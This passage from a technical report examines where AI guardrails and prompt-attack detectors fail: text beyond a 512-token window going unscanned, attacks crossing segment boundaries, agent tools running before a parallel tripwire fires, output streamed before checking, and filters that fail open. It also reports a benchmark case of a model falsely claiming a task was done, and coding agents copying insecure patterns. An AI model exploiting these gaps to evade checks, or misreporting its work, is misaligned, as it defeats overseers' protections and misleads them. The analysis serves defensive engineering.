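Meta recommends splitting prompts longer than 512 tokens into segments and scanning them in parallel. The code sample just above this advice scores two short texts, "Hello, world!" and a one-line attack, and doesn't show how to split a longer one. Meta also doesn't explain on that page what happens to text beyond the limit, which depends on the program running the model. If that program cuts the text at 512 tokens, the detector returns an ordinary score for the beginning and the rest goes unchecked, as with long comments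 in Perspective API.

One scan would cover about 17% of a 3,000-token web page. Six segments would cover all of it, but an attack that crosses the boundary between two segments might look harmless in both. Overlapping the segments by 64 tokens reduces that risk but requires seven scans.

Splitting also raises the number of false alarms. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments and the program blocks a page when any segment is flagged, the chance of blocking a harmless page is

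1 − (1 − 0.01)⁷ ≈ 0.07

or about 7%. The calculation assumes that errors in different segments are independent, which is unlikely for similar text, so the real increase may be smaller. Still, an integrator who chose a threshold using short messages should test it again on long documents.

Suppliers explain this limit differently. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, which describes the smaller version of the model, recommends splitting inputs "to ensure violations are detected". The page of the same name from Groq, which hosts the model, lists splitting as a best practice "for optimal performance". A developer could read Groq's wording as advice about speed and skip the step.

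Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M* gives the same window and the same advice for the original model. Meta's page for that model on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, listed about 4.5 million downloads in September 2026. The download count doesn't show how many products use the model or how many of those products split long texts.

### Is documenting the condition enough?

In all these cases, a developer can turn on the protection, run a simple test and get the expected result. The test may use the AWS console, a single agent or a short message, so it never includes the traffic that goes unchecked in the finished product. The suppliers document these limits, but often in a note that developers can miss if they just copy the nearest code sample.

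A supplier can fairly reply that it documented the condition. AWS writes that developers "must always use input tags" with InvokeModel, and its example in the same guide includes them. The limits are also reasonable, because a filter that blocked the bank's own instructions would be useless, and running every guardrail on every agent would add cost and delay. Only the integrator knows which text comes from untrusted sources and which tools can cause harm.

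This reply is strongest for Meta's detector. Meta supplies a model that integrators run in their own programs, so Meta can't see whether they split a document first. Meta could still show the splitting in its first code sample. OpenAI's limits are also easy to work around once a developer knows them, because tool guardrails exist for the developer's own tools.

The reply is weaker for Bedrock's tags. A developer can follow AWS's instructions for attaching a guardrail without learning that the prompt-attack filter needs the tags. Even a clear explanation may not be enough, as the misread sentiment scores showed. AWS receives both the guardrail's settings and the prompt, so its service could detect when the filter is on but the tags are missing. It already returns an error when the configuration field is missing.

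Integrators can test a guardrail's coverage themselves by putting a harmless phrase that it should block in each place where text enters the product, including a tool result, a later agent's input and the end of a long document. If the phrase gets through, either the guardrail doesn't check that route or the detector misjudged the text. Submitting the same phrase directly to the detector will usually show which.

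## When a guardrail runs and what happens if it fails

Even a guardrail that checks every route into a product can return its result too late, after an agent has acted or the user has read the answer. It can also return no result, because of an outage or a misconfiguration, and the product then has to stop or continue without the check. Suppliers choose defaults for both situations, and several of these defaults favor speed and availability over protection.

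### A tool that runs before the tripwire

OpenAI's Agents SDK runs input guardrails in parallel with the agent by default. OpenAI warns that by the time a guardrail triggers, the model "may already have consumed tokens or run tools". Developers who want the agent to wait until the guardrail finishes have to choose blocking mode, which takes one setting.

Suppose an agent manages a company's files and has a guardrail against requests to delete them. The guardrail takes 0.8 seconds, and the agent needs 0.6 seconds to call its delete tool. With these invented times, a forbidden request goes as follows:

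| Time | Parallel mode (default) | Blocking mode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Guardrail and agent start | Guardrail starts |
| 0.6 seconds | Agent deletes the file | Guardrail is still checking |
| 0.8 seconds | Tripwire stops the run | Tripwire fires and the agent never starts |

The program receives the same tripwire error in both modes, so a developer can't tell from the error alone that the file is gone.

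Parallel mode saves time on harmless requests, which make up most of the traffic. If the guardrail takes g seconds and the agent takes a seconds, the user waits for:

parallel mode: max(g, a)

blocking mode: g + a

If an agent needs 3 seconds to answer, the user waits 3 seconds in parallel mode and 3.8 seconds in blocking mode. Running the guardrail in parallel has little downside for a chatbot that only writes text, as long as the chatbot waits for the guardrail to finish before showing the answer.

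In *Wait to run the Agent first step until Input guardrails is complete*, the GitHub user rach (2025) raised the problem with a similar example, a rule against deleting files for an agent with file system access, and proposed that the Python SDK wait for the guardrail to finish. An OpenAI maintainer closed the proposal three days later, saying that the SDK was working as intended and documented, and that developers could run a check in their own code before starting the agent. When rach asked for the reason, the maintainer cited latency. The user's comment, "I can work around it, now that I know the behavior", suggests that the documentation had not made the behavior clear to at least one careful user. By December 2025, OpenAI offered blocking mode in its JavaScript SDK but kept parallel mode as the default.

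Another user, adeelmc, reported in *Input guardrail tripwire allows tool execution to continue after exception is raised* that version 0.1.0 of the Python SDK kept calling tools after the tripwire had fired. OpenAI has since released related fixes. NewReleases' *pypi openai-agents 0.14.1* lists a Python fix that stops tool calls in streamed runs once the SDK detects that the tripwire has fired. NewReleases' *github openai/openai-agents-js v0.4.13* lists a JavaScript fix that makes runs without streaming wait for parallel input guardrails before completing the model's turn. The Python fix can't prevent a tool call that finishes before the guardrail does, such as the deletion in the table.

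OpenAI's sample code is now safer than its default setting. In September 2025, the homework example in OpenAI's JavaScript guide didn't set a mode, so developers who copied it got the default, parallel mode. By December, the example set blocking mode, as do the JavaScript and Python samples in a separate OpenAI guide from November 2026. Developers who write a guardrail without copying a recent sample still get parallel mode unless they know to change it.

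Blocking mode slows down every request, which is hard to justify for an agent that mostly chats and rarely deletes anything. An integrator can instead leave the input guardrail in parallel mode and put a tool guardrail on the delete tool, so that the tool check delays only deletions. An output guardrail could not prevent a deletion, because OpenAI's Python SDK always runs it after the agent has finished.

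For sensitive actions, the SDK can also pause until a person approves the tool call. However, the approval sample in OpenAI's November 2026 guide prints "Approval required" with the tool's name, then approves the request in the next line without asking anyone and cancels order 123. The shortcut is understandable in a short sample with no screen for asking a person, but a developer who copies it without adding a human approval step gets a program that approves every cancellation the model requests.

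In OpenAI's separate Guardrails library, when a check runs depends on the stage the developer puts it in. Preflight checks run before the model, input checks run alongside it, and output checks run on the text it generates. OpenAI gives moderation as an example of a preflight check in its quickstart, but the sample configuration puts moderation in the input stage. A developer who copies the configuration will therefore run moderation alongside the model.

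The order of steps in the integrator's own code matters too. If a chatbot adds the user's message to the conversation before checking it, a blocked message stays in the history, and the chatbot sends it to the model again with every later message. By February 2026, OpenAI had added a sample to the quickstart that saves a message only after the guardrails have passed it.

### Text that reaches the user before the check

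Many chat products stream their answers, showing the text as the model writes it. The supplier then has to decide whether each piece of text goes first to the user or to the guardrail.

NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* describes how NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit, checks text that is streamed to users. Streaming is off by default for products that check their outputs, and a developer who tries to use it gets an error message with instructions for turning streaming on or doing without it. Once streaming is on, the toolkit sends text to the user before checking it, unless the developer sets `stream_first` to False. The toolkit checks 200 new tokens, or about 150 words, at a time. It also includes the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk so that the detector can judge a sentence that spans two chunks.

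Suppose a long answer contains a violation at token 120 that the detector recognizes. By default, the toolkit sends tokens 1 to 200 to the user before checking them. The check then finds the violation and ends the stream with an error message, but the user has already received all 200 tokens. If the developer sets `stream_first` to False, the toolkit checks those tokens before sending them, so the user waits for the check and receives only the error.

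More generally, with a chunk size of c and a violation at token v, the user receives this many tokens (the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up):

sent before checking: c × ⌈v/c⌉

checked before sending: c × (⌈v/c⌉ − 1)

NVIDIA also suggests a chunk size of 50 for low latency and 300 for safety. The table applies the formulas to a violation at token 120.

| Chunk size | Sent before checking | Checked before sending |
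|---|---|---|
| 50 | Tokens 1–150 | Tokens 1–100 |
| 200 (default) | Tokens 1–200 | None |
| 300 | Tokens 1–300 | None |

Smaller chunks reduce how much text follows a violation, but users still see the violation itself unless the guardrail checks each chunk before it is displayed. Smaller chunks also require more checks, 12 instead of 3 for a 600-token answer.

Even when each chunk is checked before the user sees it, part of a violation can get through. If a threat begins at token 190 but the detector can't recognize it until token 210, the first chunk passes. The 50-token overlap helps the detector catch the threat in the second chunk, but the user has already seen its first words.

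The application could remove the text from the screen when the error arrives. At 240 words a minute, a person takes more than 20 seconds to reach token 120, so a fast check would usually finish before the user read that far. But the integrator has to write the code to remove the text, and removing it doesn't help if another program has already acted on it. One Python sample in NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* has a comment where developers should add a check for the error, then a line that prints whatever arrives. If developers copy the sample unchanged, the user may see the harmful text and then a raw error message.

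NVIDIA tested streaming with 20 requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first token took an average of 0.55 seconds to arrive with streaming and 3.68 seconds without it. The longest wait was 0.93 seconds with streaming and 7.42 seconds without it. Suppliers have good reason to offer streaming, because a delay of several seconds before every reply can make a chatbot feel slow.

The measurement doesn't justify sending text before checking it, because NVIDIA compared streaming in the default order with no streaming. According to NVIDIA, checking first adds the time the check takes on each chunk. The delay may be longer for the first chunk. NVIDIA's diagrams show a full chunk collecting before any text goes out in either order, but GPT-4o would have to write very fast to produce 200 tokens in 0.55 seconds, so the default order may send text sooner than the diagrams show. If it does, checking first also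 makes users wait for the model to write the first chunk. A developer could shorten that wait with smaller chunks.

Other suppliers run their checks at different times. In OpenAI's Guardrails library, streaming is off by default, and all guardrails finish before the user sees the output. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* labels streaming "Fast but Less Safe" and warns that violating content "may briefly appear before guardrails trigger". Portkey, which makes software for routing requests to AI models, checks a streamed answer only after the stream has ended. It reports the results to the application but doesn't block the answer or try again, so the application has to respond to text it has already received.

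By default, Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, holds back streamed text until its content filter has checked it. Customers can instead choose an asynchronous filter, which lets text through immediately. Microsoft guarantees that this filter will flag a violation within about 1,000 characters, or very roughly 250 tokens, so a similar amount of text can reach the user before a violation is flagged as with NVIDIA's default.

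AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting guide for a web development toolkit, lists switching to the asynchronous filter as one of the fixes users have reported for text that arrives slowly and in big chunks. A developer who switches to get smoother text also lets end users see text that the filter hasn't checked.

### When the check cannot run

A check can fail because the network is down, the detector takes too long or the settings contain a mistake. A product fails open if it then lets the request through, and fails closed if it blocks the request.

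OpenAI's Guardrails library fails open by default. If a guardrail can't run, the library returns `tripwire_triggered=False`, the same value as for a harmless message, and the request continues. OpenAI calls this "Fail-Safe Mode". A developer can switch to "Fail-Secure Mode", in which a failed check raises an error. OpenAI listed this default in its Python quickstart in November 2025 and February 2026, and the TypeScript version has the same default.

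In engineering, a fail-safe device moves to its least dangerous state when it breaks, as with the air brakes on many trains, which engage when they lose pressure. A guardrail that was fail-safe in this sense would block the request when it failed. OpenAI's names instead match the convention for electric door locks, where a fail-safe lock opens in a power cut and a fail-secure lock stays shut. Opening a door lets people escape from a fire, but letting requests past a failed guardrail only keeps the service running. A developer who knows the engineering meaning could easily mistake the default for the cautious setting.

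OpenAI gives an invalid model name as its example of a failure. Some guardrails use a language model to judge the text, and if the developer mistypes that model's name, every one of those checks fails. In the default mode, the chatbot answers normally and the guardrail never blocks anything. Strict mode would produce an error on the first test message, so developers have good reason to use it at least during testing.

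When a guardrail in the library does run and detects a violation, it blocks the request by default, according to OpenAI's *Tripwires*. The moderation sample behind the homework chatbot does the reverse. It stops when a check fails but not when a check flags an answer. A developer who knows one of these OpenAI products could easily make wrong assumptions about the other.

Another problem is that the main code sample in the library's quickstart tries to catch the tripwire error by name but never imports that name. When a guardrail blocks a message, the program therefore crashes with an undefined name error instead of printing the reason for the block, though the blocked text still doesn't get through. The sample's test message, "Hello world", shouldn't trigger anything, so a developer may not discover the mistake until a guardrail first blocks a message.

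Mend's *Error handling* describes another guardrail library with the same setting and the same default. Mend also calls the default "fail-safe", but its library adds `execution_failed=True` to the result, so an application can distinguish a failed check from a harmless message. Mend's *Enforcement* explains that the library only reports violations by default, so developers have to take the extra step of changing a setting to make violations raise an error.

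Azure's content filter also fails open. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains that if the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request "still completes without content filtering". The application receives the answer with status code 200, which normally means success. The only sign of the failure is an error in the `content_filter_results` field, with the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft tells developers to check for this error.

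Microsoft's *Content filtering* described the same behavior in October 2024, but its example put the error in a field called `content_filter_result`, without the final "s". If the service uses the newer name, a program based on the older example will look in the wrong field and treat an unfiltered answer as a filtered one.

Such failures can last for days. In *GPT-4 content_filter_error*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users of models hosted on Azure reported this error, and one had been getting it for four days. They were mainly trying to get their requests to work. One participant pointed out that the message seemed to mean the text wasn't being filtered, but the thread doesn't show how much text went unfiltered.

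### The cost of stopping and the cost of going on

Suppliers have a reasonable argument for failing open. Suppose a forum's guardrail receives 100,000 messages, 1% of them harmful, and fails at random on 0.5%. That leaves 500 messages unchecked, of which about 5 are harmful. Failing closed would stop those 5 but also block 495 harmless messages, or 99 for each harmful one. In the earlier threshold example, the forum could catch more harmful messages with about 15 false alarms for each additional one caught, so failing closed looks like an inefficient way to gain protection.

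Failing closed also makes the product depend on the guardrail's uptime. If the model is available 99.9% of the time and the guardrail 99.5%, and they fail independently, both work about 99.4% of the time. In a 30-day month, the expected downtime rises from about 43 minutes to 4.3 hours. That downtime can itself harm people who rely on the product in an emergency.

This argument assumes that failures are brief and random. A mistyped model name makes every check fail, so all 1,000 harmful messages on the forum would go unchecked instead of 5. Attackers can also look for messages that break the check, such as ones long enough to make it time out. Far more than 1% of the unchecked messages would then be harmful.

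The argument also treats all harmful requests as equally serious. Missing one insult on a forum may matter less than blocking 99 messages, but a deleted database probably matters more than 99 delayed requests. In its November 2026 guide, OpenAI tells developers of authorized cybersecurity agents to review sensitive tool calls before they run, and to "fail closed if review times out or becomes unavailable". OpenAI's Guardrails library does the opposite by default, but the products have different risks.

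An integrator can apply the same distinction within one product by letting the chatbot keep responding during an outage while blocking any tool that can delete files or spend money. To do this, the integrator has to know how each check fails. Arcjet's *How do I screen inbound prompts in OpenAI Agents SDK?* states this directly: "Direct guard() fails open."

Strict mode also requires the integrator to write code that catches the error and to decide what to show the user. Developers of older AI applications often left such errors unhandled.

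### A reversed condition in sample code

The homework check in OpenAI's JavaScript guide screens messages to a customer support agent. A second agent, the checker, reads the user's message and sets a field called `isMathHomework` to true or false. The next line decides whether to fire the tripwire. In the guide as it stood on March 19, 2026, that line was reversed, so the tripwire fired when `isMathHomework === false`.

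OpenAI's separate guide from November 2026 uses `isMathHomework === true` for the same example, which matches its purpose. The table compares the two conditions for each result the checker can give.

| Checker's result | `=== false` (March 2026) | `=== true` (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, this is homework | Lets it through | Blocks it |
| No, this is not homework | Blocks it | Lets it through |
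| Nothing returned | Lets it through | Lets it through |

The last row shows that both versions fail open. If the checker finishes without a result, JavaScript treats the field as `undefined`, which equals neither `true` nor `false`, so the tripwire doesn't fire. A developer who wants the guardrail to fail closed could write `isMathHomework !== false`, which differs from the reversed line by one character and lets a message through only if the checker returns `false`.

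The Python sample in the November guide reads the field directly, so it stops with an error if there is no result. The JavaScript sample, shown next to it as a version of the same guardrail, starts the support agent instead.

The reversed line replaced a correct one. Dated copies of OpenAI's guides show when the condition changed:

| Date | Guide | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Agents SDK, English | `?? false` |
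| December 18, 2025 | Agents SDK, English | `?? false` |
| March 19, 2026 | Agents SDK, English | `=== false` |
| May 19, 2026 | Agents SDK, Japanese | `=== false` |
| June 8, 2026 | Agents SDK, Korean | `=== false` |
| June 8, 2026 | Agents SDK, Chinese | `?? false` |
| November 23, 2026 | Separate guide, English | `=== true` |

The earlier condition, `isMathHomework ?? false`, uses the checker's answer if there is one and false otherwise. It blocks homework correctly and lets a message through when the checker returns nothing. OpenAI must have introduced the reversed condition between December 18 and March 19. The output guardrail further down the March guide still used the correct form.

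The error then appeared in OpenAI's Japanese and Korean guides. The Chinese guide kept the correct line, probably because it was older. It also lacked the section on tool guardrails found in the March guide. Developers could have copied opposite guardrails on the same day in June, depending on which language they read.

The dated copies don't show that OpenAI corrected the Agents SDK guide. The correct condition appears in November, but in a different guide.

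There is no evidence that anyone used the reversed line in a product, and a developer who did would probably notice quickly, because the support agent would refuse ordinary support questions. The missing result is harder to notice, because every JavaScript version of the example from September 2025 to November 2026 then lets the message through without an error.

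## Coding agents as readers of documentation

Many integrators now leave the connecting code to a coding agent, an AI system that reads documentation and writes or edits code with little human input. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) cites a 2026 survey of over 15,000 professional developers in which 68% used such agents daily at work. The agent chooses which sample code to follow and which settings to leave unchanged, and the developer may never open the supplier's guide.

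### Training data and fetched pages

A documentation page can affect the code an agent writes in two ways. The agent's language model may have learned from the page during training, along with tutorials, forum answers and projects that copied it. The agent may also fetch the page while it works, which adds the text to the model's context, the material it can use for the current task.

A model's training data can be out of date. A model trained mostly on Google's older pages could leave out the thresholds for Gemini's filters and tell the developer that the filters are on, although they are now off by default.

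Nobody appears to have tested that case, but *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) covers a similar one, in which library functions had changed. When models failed to adopt a change, they left out the new feature 42.1% of the time and used the old version 16.4% of the time. Adding structured documentation to a short description of the change raised the adoption rate by 24% and the share of programs that ran by 57%.

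Fetching the current page can correct an agent's outdated knowledge, but the agent needs a reason to fetch it. If a supplier renames a function, the old code stops with an error, which prompts the agent to look for the new name. But when Google changed its default, the old code kept running, so there was no error to prompt a check.

### What models take from a page

In *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested which parts of a documentation page help a model use an unfamiliar library. They chose four Python libraries that appear in relatively little public code: Polars, Ibis and GeoPandas for data analysis, and Ivy for machine learning. The test covered 1,017 APIs, each a single function documented with a description, a list of parameters and example code.

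Each task gave the model a short program with one line missing and the result the program should produce. In one task, the model saw the lists [1, 2, 3] and [4, 5, 6] and the expected result [5, 7, 9], and had to write the call to Ivy's `add` function. A search program retrieved five pages of documentation per task. Averaged over four models, these pages raised the success rate on every library. The smallest increase was 83%, on Ivy (from about 41% to 76%), and the largest was 220%, on Polars (from about 18% to 59%).

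The researchers then deleted one part of the documentation at a time. Deleting the descriptions changed little, and deleting the parameter lists even helped slightly. Deleting the examples did the most damage, as the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, one of the two stronger models, show:

| Documentation supplied | Success rate across the four libraries |
|---|---|
| Five retrieved pages | 66–82% |
| Five retrieved pages without examples | 22–39% |
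| The correct page only | 79–90% |
| The correct page only, without examples | 56–84% |

Much of the drop came from the search. Without example code to match, the search programs ranked the correct page in the top five for at most a third of the tasks. The drop was much smaller when the researchers supplied the correct page themselves.

Even the smaller loss probably overstates how much an example helps in a real project. The researchers made each task from an example in the documentation and left that example on the page, so the model could often copy the missing line. They did this to find the upper limit of how much documentation can help.

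A further test was closer to ordinary work. For 133 Ivy functions with several examples each, the researchers supplied the correct page with an example that did not match the task:

| Model | No page | Full page | Page without the example | Example only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 56% | 83% | 84% | 77% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44% | 79% | 83% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 41% | 69% | 80% | 62% |
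| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 44% | 66% | 78% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 58% | 85% | 83% | 74% |

Documentation with a mismatched example was better than none, but the first four models did better still with the text alone. They often copied the wrong usage from the mismatched example. In one task the correct setting was "SAME", but the example used "VALID", and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B wrote "VALID". After the researchers added four more examples, two with each value, the model chose correctly.

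The last model in the table reasons at length before it answers, and Chen and colleagues saw it adapt examples to the task. But keeping the example gained it only two tasks out of 133, which is weak evidence that reasoning prevents the copying.

Some models also followed the example when it contradicted the text. GPT-4o-mini's success rate fell by 37% when the researchers put a slightly wrong function name in the example code, and by 3% when they put it in the text. AWS's guide to company-wide guardrails advises choosing "ignore", but the sample below that advice sets "honor". A model that follows the example over the text would write "honor".

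### Newer models that can try again

The models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025, and none of them could run its code and correct it. *NovelAPIBench* (2026) supports the finding about examples. Models given only examples used an unfamiliar API correctly in 67.2% of first attempts, compared with 43.0% when given only its name and parameters and 3.2% when given only a description of how it works. At least part of that test again used a Qwen2.5-Coder model, so it doesn't settle how current models behave.

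Agents that can run their code may need documentation less. In *BIM Information Extraction Through LLM-based Adaptive Exploration*, Hellin, Jang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that answers questions about digital models of buildings by writing Python, running it, reading the output and trying again. On 514 questions, adding documentation for the library made no real difference to the stronger of two language models, which went from 56.0% to 56.6%, while the weaker one rose from 25.7% to 30.6%. Retrying mattered far more, since the stronger model scored only 19.1% when it could run its code just once.

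Hellin and colleagues caution that the library is mature and probably well represented in the models' training data. A new guardrail library wouldn't have that advantage. Trial and error works only when a mistake shows up in the output. The homework chatbot runs without an error, so an agent that tests it gets no sign that flagged answers still reach the student.

*Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of tasks on business services such as file storage and calendars, describes a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5, working without documentation, called the wrong part of a service, received empty responses and wrongly reported that it had finished the task. When given the relevant documentation, it called the right part and completed the task. Across nine models, relevant documentation raised the pass rate by 7.0 percentage points, although it lowered Claude Haiku's pass rate on calendar tasks by 11.9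 points.

### Instruction files

Developers can also put instructions for coding agents in AGENTS.md, a README for agents that is kept alongside the project's code. Many agents load this file automatically. More than 60,000 public projects have one, according to the format's website.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested whether these files help. The 138 tasks were bug fixes and new features from 12 Python projects whose developers had written an instruction file. Four agents attempted every task with the developers' file, with an AI-generated file, and with no file. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points and the generated ones lowered it by 2, but neither difference was statistically significant. Generated files raised the cost by 20% or more, and developers' files by up to 19%.

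The agents did follow the instructions, though. They used uv, a tool for installing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Part of that gap may be because the projects that mention uv are the ones that use it. But agents also ran more tests when they had a file than when they did the same tasks without one, which explains part of the extra cost.

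This result is more encouraging for safety settings than the success rates are. An agent would probably obey a line such as "check every chunk before sending it to the user", even though doing so wouldn't help it pass a test of whether the chatbot answers. The researchers didn't test security, so this is an inference from how the agents treated other instructions.

*Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) suggests what such a file should contain. In its experiments, a small model received either code alone or code with a written description. The description helped when it stated an intention or condition that the code didn't reveal, such as the rules of an access-control system, but not when it restated what the code plainly did. AWS's tag requirement for the prompt-attack filter is the useful kind of information, because nothing in an untagged request reveals it.

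An agent may not look for that condition unprompted. In the AGENTS.md experiment, the agents had internet access but used it in less than 1% of their tool calls. Most of what they needed was in the project, so they might use it more for a task that involves an outside service.

### Security flaws in AI-written code

Early research compared chatbots with the forums that developers had previously copied code from. *Just another copy and paste?* (Hamer, d’Amorim and Williams, 2024) compared 108 Java snippets from Stack Overflow with 108 that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, wrote in response to security-related questions from the site. A scanner found 248 vulnerabilities in ChatGPT's code and 302 in Stack Overflow's. ChatGPT's code had more hard-coded credentials, the type of flaw behind the Sitecore attacks, with 36 cases against 20. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, so the comparison is now mainly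 of historical interest.

Later studies still find many flaws in AI-written code. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites one study in which 45% of AI-written samples failed security tests, and another that scanned 7,703 GitHub files whose authors credited an AI tool. The scan detected at least one weakness in 12.1% of the files, with the highest rates in Python files.

In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini for the same automation scripts and found exploitable flaws in every script. Nine of the 17 types of flaw appeared in code from all three, so a developer who switches tools may get the same mistakes. An AI reviewer identified the flaws, and the study had no human-written scripts for comparison.

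These figures don't show where the flaws come from. Using models from 2026, Sun and colleagues tested one possible source, the code already in a project. In their first experiment, agents were asked to write a web application in a folder next to up to five finished applications that they didn't need for the task. The researchers prepared a secure and an insecure version of each finished application and ran 96 tasks with three models.

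Compared with having no neighbors, insecure neighbors lowered the share of applications that were both correct and secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points, while secure neighbors raised it by 4.4 points. Neighbors whose flaws couldn't occur in the new application had little effect, which suggests that the agents copied particular patterns rather than matching a generally careless style.

The second experiment used real projects in C and C++, languages in which a missing length check can let an attacker corrupt a program's memory. The researchers removed a piece of code from each project and asked the agent to write the missing part. Similar code elsewhere in the project was mostly secure in one version of the task and mostly insecure in the other. Across 20 such pairs and five models, the share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower in the insecure version. For GPT-5.6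 Sol, the share fell from 91% to 42%.

The gap is probably larger here because the agent had to read the surrounding code to do the task, as integration work often requires. If a company's first chatbot contains a flawed sample from a supplier's guide, an agent that builds the second one may reproduce the flaw without opening the guide. The researchers selected places with a known flaw and similar code nearby, so the 35.4 points are not an estimate for typical projects.

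Instructions changed the effect of neighboring code but didn't always remove it. In the web experiment, telling GLM 5.3 to follow the existing style doubled the damage from insecure neighbors, from 4.5 to 9.0 points. A warning not to bring in bugs from existing code returned Claude Opus 5 to the level it reached without neighbors, helped GLM 5.3 somewhat and made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol. Secure neighbors also helped less with the warning than with the instruction to follow their style.

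When asked to review their own vulnerable C and C++ code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked instead to explain the code, they attributed their choice to similar code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of cases.

### Documentation published for agents

Suppliers have begun to publish versions of their documentation for agents. NVIDIA offers a plain-text Markdown copy of each page of its NeMo Guardrails toolkit documentation, without menus or page design. A file called llms.txt lists the pages, another contains the full documentation, and an MCP server lets agents retrieve pages directly.

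The page on streamed answers is a good test of whether warnings survive in Markdown copies, because by default the toolkit sends text to the user before checking it. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming*, the web page for version 0.21.0, has a box labeled "Warning" which explains that the user has already received any text that a guardrail blocks. NVIDIA's Markdown copy of the current page has the same explanation without the label, though NVIDIA may have dropped the label when it revised the page rather than when it made the copy. The missing label may matter little to a language model, which can read the explanation either way, and the page also explains the risk where it describes the setting.

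The six sample configurations on the Markdown page are a bigger concern. Three set the toolkit to send text before checking it, two omit the setting and get the same behavior by default, and only the one headed "Safety-First Configuration" checks text first. An agent that reads the whole page will find the warning once or twice, alongside five samples that don't follow it.

NVIDIA also publishes a starter prompt that developers can paste into their agent, with instructions to treat the official documentation as the source of truth, check which version of the toolkit is installed and use the matching pages. This addresses outdated training data and agents' tendency not to look things up. But the prompt also includes an instruction to show the smallest working example first, "then explain optional production hardening". The smallest streaming configuration on the Markdown page is one of the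 two that omit the setting, so an agent that followed this instruction would produce a configuration that sends unchecked text to users until someone asks for the hardening.

Indexes can leave out more information than full copies of the documentation. In an undated copy of NVIDIA's llms.txt, which the company may since have replaced, each entry has a description meant to tell a language model when to read the page. The description for streaming mentions token counts but not whether output is checked before or after it is sent. A tutorial on output guardrails is described as useful for writing replies of one or two sentences, and the description for the page on security testing is "null". An agent that relies on these entries could miss the page it needs.

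Some plain-text copies are also incomplete. The Markdown version of NVIDIA's home page describes the introductory guides but omits their titles and links. DataRobot, which sells a platform for running AI models, publishes a Markdown companion to its page on connecting NVIDIA's guardrails. The companion only summarizes the topic, so an agent has to follow a link to the full web page for the instructions.

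### Reading every note or copying the commonest example

Coding agents might handle safety settings better than people do, because an agent can take in a whole page in seconds, including the notes that human developers skipped in the experiments. Conditions such as AWS's tags would then appear in the code. But agents might instead reproduce the most common example, and do so in far more products than any single careless developer could.

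In the experiments, documentation helped when it gave agents explicit instructions. Agents used the tools that an AGENTS.md file named, and stating a condition in writing helped when the code didn't reveal it. When the task left a setting open, agents copied from the code they had. One model copied "VALID" from its only example, and the latest agents followed nearby code in leaving out security checks, even though they could often recognize the flaw when asked.

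Most requests for a guardrail leave settings open. A developer who asks for a chatbot with streaming and output checks probably won't say which comes first, so the evidence favors the second view for such settings. The case is only moderately strong because the copied setting in Chen's study came from an old model, and the agents in the 2026 experiments copied from a project's code rather than from a supplier's page.

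No published experiment appears to have measured how many harmful messages get through after an agent connects a guardrail or moderation API. There is also no evidence on whether agents choose suitable thresholds. A reviewing agent can look for a missing length check because it is a mistake in any program, but the right threshold depends on who uses the product, so an agent that knows all the documentation might still have to ask who the users are.

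Agents also change how corrections spread. If NVIDIA reversed the setting in its five samples, agents that fetch the page would get the safer version the same day, sooner than a correction to a printed tutorial or forum answer could reach its readers. Models trained on the old page and agents working in projects that already contain the old setting could still write it.

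## Safer defaults, warnings and automated checks as alternatives to documentation

Suppliers had documented many of the conditions that developers missed, including the two sentiment numbers and the tags in AWS's service. A critic could conclude that if a tool is unsafe unless somebody reads its manual, the supplier should change the tool instead of improving its documentation.

Security researchers Matthew Green and Matthew Smith argued in a 2015 talk, *Developers Are Users Too*, that suppliers should design encryption libraries for ordinary developers rather than for cryptographers. In 2016 they published ten principles for such libraries, which the German university H-BRS summarizes in its design guideline *Usable Crypto APIs*. Under these principles, a library should be easy to use even without documentation, incorrect use should cause visible errors, and defaults should be safe and never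 ambiguous. Where possible, ordinary functions should include cryptographic protection, so that most developers never have to deal with it.

In its secure-by-design guidance, CISA similarly asks manufacturers to ship products that are safe without extra configuration. It prefers a "loosening guide", which explains the risks of turning protections off, to a "hardening guide", which lists protections that customers have to turn on.

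By these standards, the homework chatbot's moderation check is badly designed, because a developer who ignores a flag gets no error. An SDK could instead withhold flagged answers unless the developer's code explicitly released them. Developers would still need examples with a better design, though, since the Stuttgart students who had a simpler library but no matching example completed no more of their task.

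### A safer default in PyTorch

In 2025, PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI models, adopted a safer default for `torch.load`, which developers use to load saved models. `torch.load` uses Python's pickle format, in which a file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects. Those instructions can call any function, so a malicious file can run an attacker's code as soon as somebody loads it.

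PyTorch had a restricted mode for loading files that permits only a short list of functions, enough to rebuild a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Developers had to turn this mode on themselves until version 2.6, released on January 29, 2025, made it the default (PyTorch, 2025). *BC-Breaking Change*, a post by mikaylagawarecki on PyTorch's developer forum, explained that the library had warned of the change since version 2.4. It also listed the types of file that would stop loading and recommended a program that finds the affected lines of code.

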